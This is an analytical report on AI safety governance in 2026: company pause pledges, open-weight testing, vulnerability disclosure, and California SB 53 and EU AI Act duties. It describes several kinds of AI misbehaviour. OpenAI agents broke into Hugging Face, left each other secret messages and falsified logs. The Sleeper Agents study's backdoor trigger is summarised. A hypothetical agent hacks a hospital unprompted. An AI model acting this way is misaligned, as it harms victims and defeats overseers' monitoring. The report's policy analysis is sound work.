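The reviewers' specific findings are more informative than the letter grades. None of the companies had run human uplift trials on the main models in the index, and almost none had obtained a fully independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. That delay is a serious gap if a model can do damage before release.

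### From a duty to pause to an option

The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. The companies' documents support this most clearly for Anthropic.

Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The February 2026 version dropped this requirement. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces detailed safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever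 it sees fit.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others that a danger was real, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some safeguards planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. On the last point, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made its future requirements easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

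People still disagree about whether this broke a promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer from Anthropic said that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if its rivals did not make similar ones. The writer accepted that Anthropic was responsible for people thinking it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

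A company that writes its own standard can usually change a rule before breaking it. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, saying that rushed tests would be worse. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. That same month it narrowed the security part of the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. These changes to the standard may have been sensible, but Anthropic didn't need approval from anyone outside the company to make them.

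OpenAI's pledge changed less than the institute's summary suggests. The 2025 framework still requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level, but it lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards would then do less to reduce the overall risk. It must announce the change, conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition could require very little of OpenAI if the other developer is very careless.

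OpenAI faced a test of the duty to halt in August 2026, after the institute had finished collecting evidence. Its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then found that Astra might be Critical. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It had also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

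This is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept expensive delays without a legal order, although it comes from OpenAI itself and the pause followed a real break-in. The pause was also only partial, because some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter controls. OpenAI did not say whether these controls met the Critical standard that its framework requires before development can continue, and on 18 August it still planned to revise the framework. It released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, though it initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers. *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra was OpenAI's first Critical model.

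The case against Google DeepMind and Meta is less detailed. One of the institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also retreated. All four companies had made the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can move a threshold instead of stopping development.

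Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said they would support a pause if other leading developers, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. The earlier example of two firms shows why such a promise might be easier to keep. If each firm tests only when the other does, and each can see what the other is doing, skipping the test costs a firm the $20 million it would have gained from joint testing. The arrangement fails if the firms can't check on each other. According to the Future of Life Institute, the companies have not specified what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

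### Promises kept and harm prevented

Companies have mostly kept the promises that are easy to keep or help sell a product. All 16 companies in the study by Wang and colleagues published what their models could do, which customers want to know anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information about risks with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had the resources or authority to act. Some of the others may have done these things without disclosing it.

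Even a perfect record of keeping promises would not show how much harm the promises prevented. A company can test every model and still release a dangerous one because the test was poor or the threshold too high. It can also break a rule without hurting anyone, as Anthropic probably did when its tests were three days late.

To measure what a promise prevented, researchers would need to know what the company would have done without it and what would have happened next. For its ASL-3 safeguards, for example, Anthropic says it developed better filters for dangerous questions and answers in order to comply with its policy. This suggests that the policy changed the company's conduct. Anthropic does not say how many weapons plots the filters stopped, or whether any of the people they blocked could have succeeded.

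Researchers have compared pollution by members and non-members of the chemical industry's voluntary programme. AI companies offer little data for a similar comparison, and outsiders may be learning less about these companies than before. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that transparency about the most widely used kind of AI model fell in 2025 after improving in 2024.

Suppose two companies each develop 10 dangerous models and promise to test them all and publish a summary. The first sets strict thresholds and withholds 5 models, while the second sets loose thresholds and releases all 10. Both have kept their promise, and they would get the same score on a yes-or-no checklist.

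## The case for open models checked by outsiders

If outsiders could download and test the models that these two companies released, they would learn which company had released dangerous ones, whatever either had promised. In July 2026, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta defended this kind of openness in an open letter on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They wrote that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas a broad community can examine open-weight models, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards for them.

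### What testers gain from having the weights

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue that a developer's own safety team may be too small and too uniform to represent its users around the world. For example, outside researchers have found weaknesses that appear when people write to a model in less common languages.

In this invented example, each tester has a 10 percent chance of noticing a particular fault, and the testers work independently. Ten testers would have a 65 percent chance of finding it, and 16 would do slightly better than the moderate reviewer in the earlier example, which caught 80 percent of dangerous models. Fifty would almost certainly find it. But if they all use the same public test, and that test can't detect 30 percent of faults, they will find at most 70 percent, however many testers there are. More testers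 also produce more false alarms. If each has a 1 percent chance of wrongly reporting a safe model, about 40 percent of safe models will get at least one false report from 50 testers.

Researchers can also repeat one another's tests on an open model, because downloaded weights don't change. A company that sells access over the internet can update or retire a model between two tests, and the second researcher may get a different result without knowing why. Results from downloaded weights are also easier to interpret. When a closed product refuses a request, outsiders often can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it, as Longpre and colleagues point out.

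Finally, a developer can't shut out testers who have their own copy of its model. Longpre and colleagues observed that outside research concentrated on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could run on their own computers without an account that Meta could close. Governments can test foreign models in the same way, and CAISI has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, according to Just Security. But a company can still keep its best model closed, and outsiders can't learn from the weights what its staff knew about a fault before release.

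### "Enough eyeballs" in open-source software

The programmer Eric Raymond gave the argument its best-known form in his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that if enough people test a program and work on its code, someone will soon identify almost any problem, and someone will see how to fix it. He called this Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux operating system.

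Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, is the standard counterexample. OpenSSL was a free program that much of the web used to encrypt traffic. It let one computer send another a short message and ask for it back, but it did not check the length the sender claimed. A sender who overstated the length got back the message along with up to 64 kilobytes of adjacent memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The flaw went out with a new version in March 2012. Anyone could read the faulty code from then on, but the public learned of the flaw only in April 2014, after a Google researcher and a Finnish security company had each found it.

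Few people had read OpenSSL's code. The project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although a large share of the world's secure websites depended on it. Raymond told the *New York Times* that in this case there hadn't been any eyeballs. That reply defends his claim but makes it less useful, because someone deciding whether to trust a program can see that the code is public but usually can't tell how many competent people have read it.

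An outsider caught the backdoor in xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan worked on xz for more than two years, won the trust of its overworked maintainer (the person who looks after the code) and then hid code in it that would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on affected machines. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test system were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning about five weeks after the first infected version came out. The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not most of the stable versions that companies rely on.

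Freund found the xz backdoor by watching how the program behaved, not by auditing its code. Reading the public code would probably not have been enough, because the attacker had disguised part of the backdoor as test files and included the script that activated it only in the packages people downloaded. Because xz was open, Freund could then take the program apart himself instead of reporting a slow login to a vendor and waiting, though the same openness had let a stranger become a maintainer.

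So the two cases support a weaker claim than Raymond's. Public code lets outsiders find flaws, but whether anyone looks depends partly on money and luck. The cases don't show whether open code is safer than closed code, since nobody can count the undiscovered flaws in either.

### From source code to weights

Open-weight models are less like open-source software than the name suggests. A competent programmer could have seen that a line of OpenSSL failed to check a length, but a large model's weights are billions of numbers, none of which contains the instruction to refuse a dangerous request. Testers can run the model as often as they like, measure its internal activity and, if the developer has released both versions, compare the model before and after safety training. This is closer to Freund's investigation of the slow logins than to reading code.

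Behavioural tests are bad at finding faults that appear only in rare conditions. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers led by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A tester who never set the year to 2024 would have seen a normal model. In a joint report on Chinese models, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party raised a similar concern, that the models' behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

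Developers often withhold the training data too. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) distinguishes fully open-source models, whose developers release the code, training data and weights, from open-weight ones. Without the data, outsiders can't easily check whether a developer trained its model on safety test questions, or whether someone planted examples that teach the model a hidden trigger. The xz attacker similarly put a crucial piece of the backdoor where reviewers wouldn't look.

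The letter's signatories accept that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Users can also remove the safeguards. The House committees estimate that doing so for one recent Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Testing whether an open-weight model refuses dangerous requests therefore reveals little about what a determined criminal could do with it.

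How much of Raymond's argument carries over depends on who is running the faulty copy. The people who ran OpenSSL were Heartbleed's potential victims, so they wanted the repair, and many installed it within days. A company whose open-weight customer service agent is vulnerable to hijacking would also want a repair. But if the fault is that a model can help someone attack a power grid, the person running it may be the attacker, who has no reason to install a safer version. Publishing the discovery would also tell attackers which model to download. Outside checking after release therefore works much better for faults that harm a model's own users than for dangerous capabilities.

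### Finding a flaw and fixing it

Raymond's essay quotes Torvalds as saying that finding a problem is harder than understanding it. AI has made finding problems much easier. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) notes that language models found under 20 percent of software flaws on one academic test at the beginning of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos, a model skilled at finding such flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws and reports some of them to the maintainers.

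The results offer an unusually detailed record of what happens when discoveries arrive faster than people can deal with them. They concern ordinary software, not faults in AI models. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 7,349 of the 37,966 possible flaws that its models had found. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports how VulnCheck's researcher Patrick Garrity divided them:

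| Status in the ledger on 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |

Garrity concluded that the project was overwhelming maintainers. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain the sharp tone. The figure of 217 also understates the repairs, because Anthropic (2026) counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. That is still only 12 percent of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported by then.

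By 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6 percent, according to company figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By November the share had doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of these reports were too recent for anyone to have acted on them, so the final share patched will probably be higher.

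Human review is the bottleneck both before reports are sent and after maintainers receive them. By October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and had manually reviewed about 6,000. Outside security firms confirmed 94 percent of those they checked, but Anthropic sent 3,225 others to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that VulnCheck counted as published, he rejected 19, confirmed 6 as minor and had yet to assess 9. Results from one project don't show how accurate the other reports were, but each false alarm takes a maintainer's time away from real flaws.

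The duplicates also suggest that more testers are not always better. The ledger contained only 2 duplicates in early September and more than 1,600 two months later. Garrity attributes the increase to delay, because the longer a flaw goes unfixed, the more likely someone else is to find and fix it. But an attacker with a similar AI tool could find the same flaw and use it.

AI models are harder to repair than these programs. A maintainer can correct a few lines of code and check the result, but an AI developer may have to retrain the model. Retraining can introduce new faults, and the developer can't be sure that the original fault is gone. Many companies run modified versions of open-weight models, and each has to decide whether a reported fault affects its own version. More outside testers would produce more reports, but wouldn't necessarily add people to assess and fix the faults.

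### Reporting faults in closed models

Outsiders can check closed models too if companies let them. In software, researchers commonly follow coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the company privately, gives it an agreed period (usually 90 days) to fix the flaw, and then publishes. Security specialists developed this practice over three decades, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI, and the US Food and Drug Administration has included it in its guidance on medical devices.

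AI companies have been slow to adapt their vulnerability disclosure policies to AI. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that only 18 percent of AI vendors explicitly addressed AI security in their disclosure documents. Policies covered traditional security flaws more consistently than prompt injection, the technique behind agent hijacking. A researcher who finds such a weakness may therefore not know whether the company wants to hear about it or will treat the test as misuse.

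An AI flaw can also affect several companies at once. If the same jailbreak works on models from five developers, telling only one leaves the other four exposed when the finder publishes it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for flaw reports and a shared system for sending them to everyone affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such a system might use tags to route reports. Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, for instance, and a government agency could subscribe to those about cybersecurity.

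Outside checks don't help if testers are afraid to report. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported that most leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited the jailbreaking and other tests that researchers use to find safety flaws. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its system plagiarised other people's pictures. A company might also sue testers under US laws against unauthorised access to computers or bypassing technical locks.

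The 2024 paper "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith (a legal safe harbour) or close their accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep them confidential for an agreed period and avoid harming users. Companies would not be the sole judges of good faith, although Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time gave them that power. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its own protection to research on model safety.

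Attackers could pretend to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues have a good answer to this for lawsuits, because a court can judge afterwards whether someone followed the rules. Suspensions are harder, because a company has to respond to suspicious activity before it knows who is behind it. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance, or that companies offer a transparent appeal to anyone they suspend.

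In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith tests, to waive some restrictions in their terms and to support the researcher if someone else sues. The safe harbour builds on a 2022 Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security research. HackerOne had asked the department to clarify how that policy applies to AI, as CyberScoop reported. But adoption is voluntary, and the protection covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls.

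A safe harbour gives outsiders permission to test a closed model but doesn't give them its weights, so they still can't examine it as thoroughly as an open one. However, the developer of a closed model can fix it for every user at once, or withdraw it. For dangerous capabilities, this is a major advantage over open release if the developer is willing to act on what testers report.

### The dispute over open weights in 2026

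Much of the July letter is about economics. The signatories, who eventually numbered more than 200, expect open-weight models to reduce costs, strengthen competition and give customers more control over their data. Google and OpenAI signed within days even though they sell mostly closed models, but Anthropic had not signed, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

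On safety, the signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They acknowledge "real and distinct risks" but oppose a ban and want protections tied to demonstrated harms. Waiting for demonstrated harm is sensible when developers can repair faults later, but risky when nobody can recall the model. The letter gives no figures on how many faults outsiders have found in open models or how many of those faults developers have fixed. Many signatories also sell chips, computing or services to people who use open models.

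The House committees published their report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation. Their Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compared Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment that Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. American companies already rely on Chinese models. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, which also signed the July letter, had approved 25 families of Chinese models.

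The committees' most serious safety evidence concerns hacking. In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees did not name the developer in their foreword, and American developers compete with Zhipu, but the US standards agency NIST also judged Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber tasks. The chairs also cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean financial institutions.

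Both sides can cite the five-month gap. Supporters of open weights can argue that keeping Mythos closed did not keep its abilities from becoming available elsewhere for long. Their opponents can argue that it gave defenders five months to prepare, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. The value of the delay depends on how many flaws people fix in that time, and most of the flaws Anthropic reported still had no known patch in November.

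The two sides agree on more than the report's tone suggests. The committees accept that companies greatly reduce the risk of sending user data to China when they run a Chinese model on American servers, which they can do only because the weights are downloadable. The committees' 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and systematic testing of Chinese models, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The committees would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, but the July letter does not mention China. An article in Just Security takes a middle position, in which the government would gather the evidence companies need to manage the risks of Chinese models, rather than banning the models or ignoring the risks.

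One of the committees' recommendations, an AI bill of materials listing the models inside a product, would help outside checking whatever country a model comes from. Companies can download a model, adapt and rename it, and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from. When a tester reports a fault in the original, people using the renamed copy have no way of knowing the warning applies to them.

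## The case for company standards backed by law: California and the European Union

Outsiders who download a model can look for its faults but can't learn what its developer knew before release. Supporters of a fourth approach would use the law to get that information. Companies would still design their own safety practices, but they would have to publish and follow them, report serious incidents and accept some outside checking. California and the European Union have such laws, and New York and Illinois have followed California.

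### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

The slogan comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the report after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. That bill would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting a model down. Its replacement, SB 53, requires neither. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in 2026.

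*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sets out the reasoning. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in policies that don't work, but waiting leaves the public exposed to serious risks. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design precautions but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence. Government bodies check the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better laws. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

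In the earlier example of two firms, each gained by skipping a test that would have helped them both. If both had promised to run the test, a law that enforced their promises could keep either from quietly dropping it, but the law could not make them promise.

### SB 53, duty by duty

The law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most duties apply only to large developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

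Perhaps only a few models qualify. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI that put three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. If developers make models more capable without using more computing power, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions.

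A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework has to describe how the company:

- sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and tests models against them
- applies safeguards and reviews them before release or extensive internal use
- uses outside assessors
- protects unreleased weights from theft
- responds to serious incidents
- manages risks from its own use of its models, including models that evade oversight.

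A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The law does not specify what thresholds a company should set or which safeguards are good enough. An analysis for the California Assembly called this "a very light-touch approach". The company must review its framework every year and publish any important change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

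By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years. The duty is lighter for models that stay inside the company. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

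Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
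- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The initial report needs only the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary every year.

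SB 53 also forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and update the employee who made the report each month on the company's response. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces this narrow definition to late amendments. An engineer without those duties has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in force.

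Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A large developer can be penalized for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, making a misleading statement, or breaking its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, ended up with the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. The two main differences CSIS found are that New York gives companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to report most incidents, and that its legislators removed whistleblower protections that were in an earlier draft.

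Illinois's law, SB 315, keeps California's deadlines but requires developers to be evaluated by outsiders. Legislators in California and New York put similar requirements in their bills but later removed them, in New York after fierce opposition. Under the final versions of those bills, companies only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three states define a critical safety incident identically. Any gap in California's definition therefore also exists in the other two states' definitions.

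### The first year in California

The definition was seriously tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI itself had disclosed the break-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

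Arnold and Llerena explain that nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, which left only the category for deceptive models. Writing in July, they were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to complete their task. Even if the agents had been deceptive, an attack that did little damage might not show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

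An outside investigation published in late August found that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. This strengthens the case that they were deceptive, but the evidence came from an investigation that OpenAI chose to allow. Arnold and Llerena point out the underlying problem that a company must already understand an incident quite well before the law obliges it to report it. They would require companies to report unexpected behaviour and security failures even if nobody is hurt, and would give officials power to investigate further. To keep the burden manageable, companies could report less urgent incidents at regular intervals.

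A broader duty would also produce more unimportant reports. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity problem at an AI company. That is reasonable, but a law meant to gather evidence about AI risks is too narrow when it leaves out an autonomous attack on another company.

Enforcing the frameworks has been difficult too. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI disputed this, saying that its framework was ambiguously worded and that the model's safety report had clarified the wording. In November the California attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the state's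 older unfair-competition and nuisance laws.

At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state's first official summary of incidents is not due until 2027. A low count in that summary could mean that companies had few serious incidents or that the definition of an incident excluded most of them.

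### General-purpose models in the European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models than SB 53. According to CSIS, developers of general-purpose models trained with at least 10²³ operations must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Stricter duties apply to models that pose a systemic risk, which the law presumes of any model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's AI Office can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as a systemic risk, so a company can't be sure of avoiding the stricter duties by training more efficiently.

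Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity. The Act describes these duties only broadly. The details are in the voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which experts drafted with contributions from companies and civil society groups. A company that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance. Other companies must still obey the Act, but have to show in some other way that their precautions are adequate.

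By August 2025, when the duties began to apply, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the Code. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had refused to sign.

Signatories must have outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company can't find suitable evaluators. Industry representatives objected that even this requirement went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

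Europe also defines serious incidents more broadly. A company must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment within fifteen.

The Commission had no power to enforce these duties during their first year. On 2 August 2026 it gained enforcement powers, including the power to demand a model's weights and source code. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026). Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

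In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying another part of the Act, which covers high-risk uses of AI such as choosing job applicants. The proposal did not delay the duties for general-purpose models or the start of enforcement against their developers.

### One model under both laws

In this invented example, a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and sells it in California and the European Union. The company has signed the Code. After release, an agent running on the model breaks into a hospital's computers, though no one told it to.

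| Stage | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The company publishes a safety framework and must follow it | The company notifies the Commission that the model is above the threshold |
| Internal use | It sends the state a summary of its risk assessments, normally every three months | It assesses and reduces the model's risks and protects the model from theft |
| Release | It publishes its test results in summary and needs no approval | It documents and evaluates the model, normally with outsiders, and needs no approval |
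| The agent copies patient records, but nobody is hurt | It probably doesn't have to report | It reports a serious cybersecurity breach within 5 days |
| The attack disables equipment and a patient dies | It reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if others are in imminent danger | It reports the death within 10 days |

Neither law would have stopped the release for lack of a licence. If the agent only copies records, European authorities learn about the attack, but California's may never do so. If it disables equipment and other patients are still in danger, California's reporting deadline is shorter than Europe's.

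To win a penalty under SB 53, the attorney general would have to show that the company had broken a duty, for instance by reporting late or by failing to monitor agents as it had promised in its framework. The company would not owe a penalty for the death itself. In Europe the AI Office could ask whether the company's precautions had been adequate, and could also test the model. If the company had trained the model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, SB 53 would not have required the company to report even the death, but the European rules would still have applied.

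### Too few people to check

Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services power to inspect a company or test a model, so officials can verify much less than the slogan suggests. The European Commission has that power, but it began enforcement with only the 36-person evaluation unit.

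Large fines can partly make up for a small staff. Say the invented company saves $50 million by breaking its own framework, as much as a firm gained by skipping a test in the earlier example. Even if California always caught the violation, a single fine of $1 million would leave the company $49 million better off. In Europe the maximum fine would be $600 million. If the AI Office had a 10 percent chance of catching the violation, and then imposed the maximum, the company would face an expected fine of $60 million and would do better to comply.

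The real difference is probably smaller, because regulators rarely impose the maximum and the company could also lose customers or face lawsuits in California. But hiring more inspectors would not be enough for SB 53 to deter a company that could save tens of millions of dollars by violating it. Legislators would have to raise the penalty or let the attorney general count each day as a separate violation.

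### Independent auditors

Supporters of these laws also propose that private auditors do much of the checking. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws to prepare for this, as StateScoop reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a system for approving independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence.

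Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). SB 813 gives them some incentive to hire one, because an audit would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" their liability if someone later sued over harm. The state has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organisations, and the auditor registry does not become mandatory until 2029.

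An auditor also needs enough freedom to follow the evidence. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack, but limited them to an 18-day period that began on 26 June, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the researchers also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem. They learned a great deal about the agents' behaviour, but much less about whether the company had been careless.

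A law could give auditors access to the whole period and forbid the company from excluding such questions. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, asked officials to consider going further by placing auditors in the largest developers' offices. That would help auditors notice problems earlier, but they may be less independent if they work there and depend on the developer for their pay.

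There may not be enough qualified auditors either. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The Code's exception for companies that can't find suitable evaluators is practical while the profession is small, but it could excuse a company that doesn't look very hard. A regulator could prevent this by keeping a list of qualified evaluators and asking the company why it rejected them.

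### Weak frameworks

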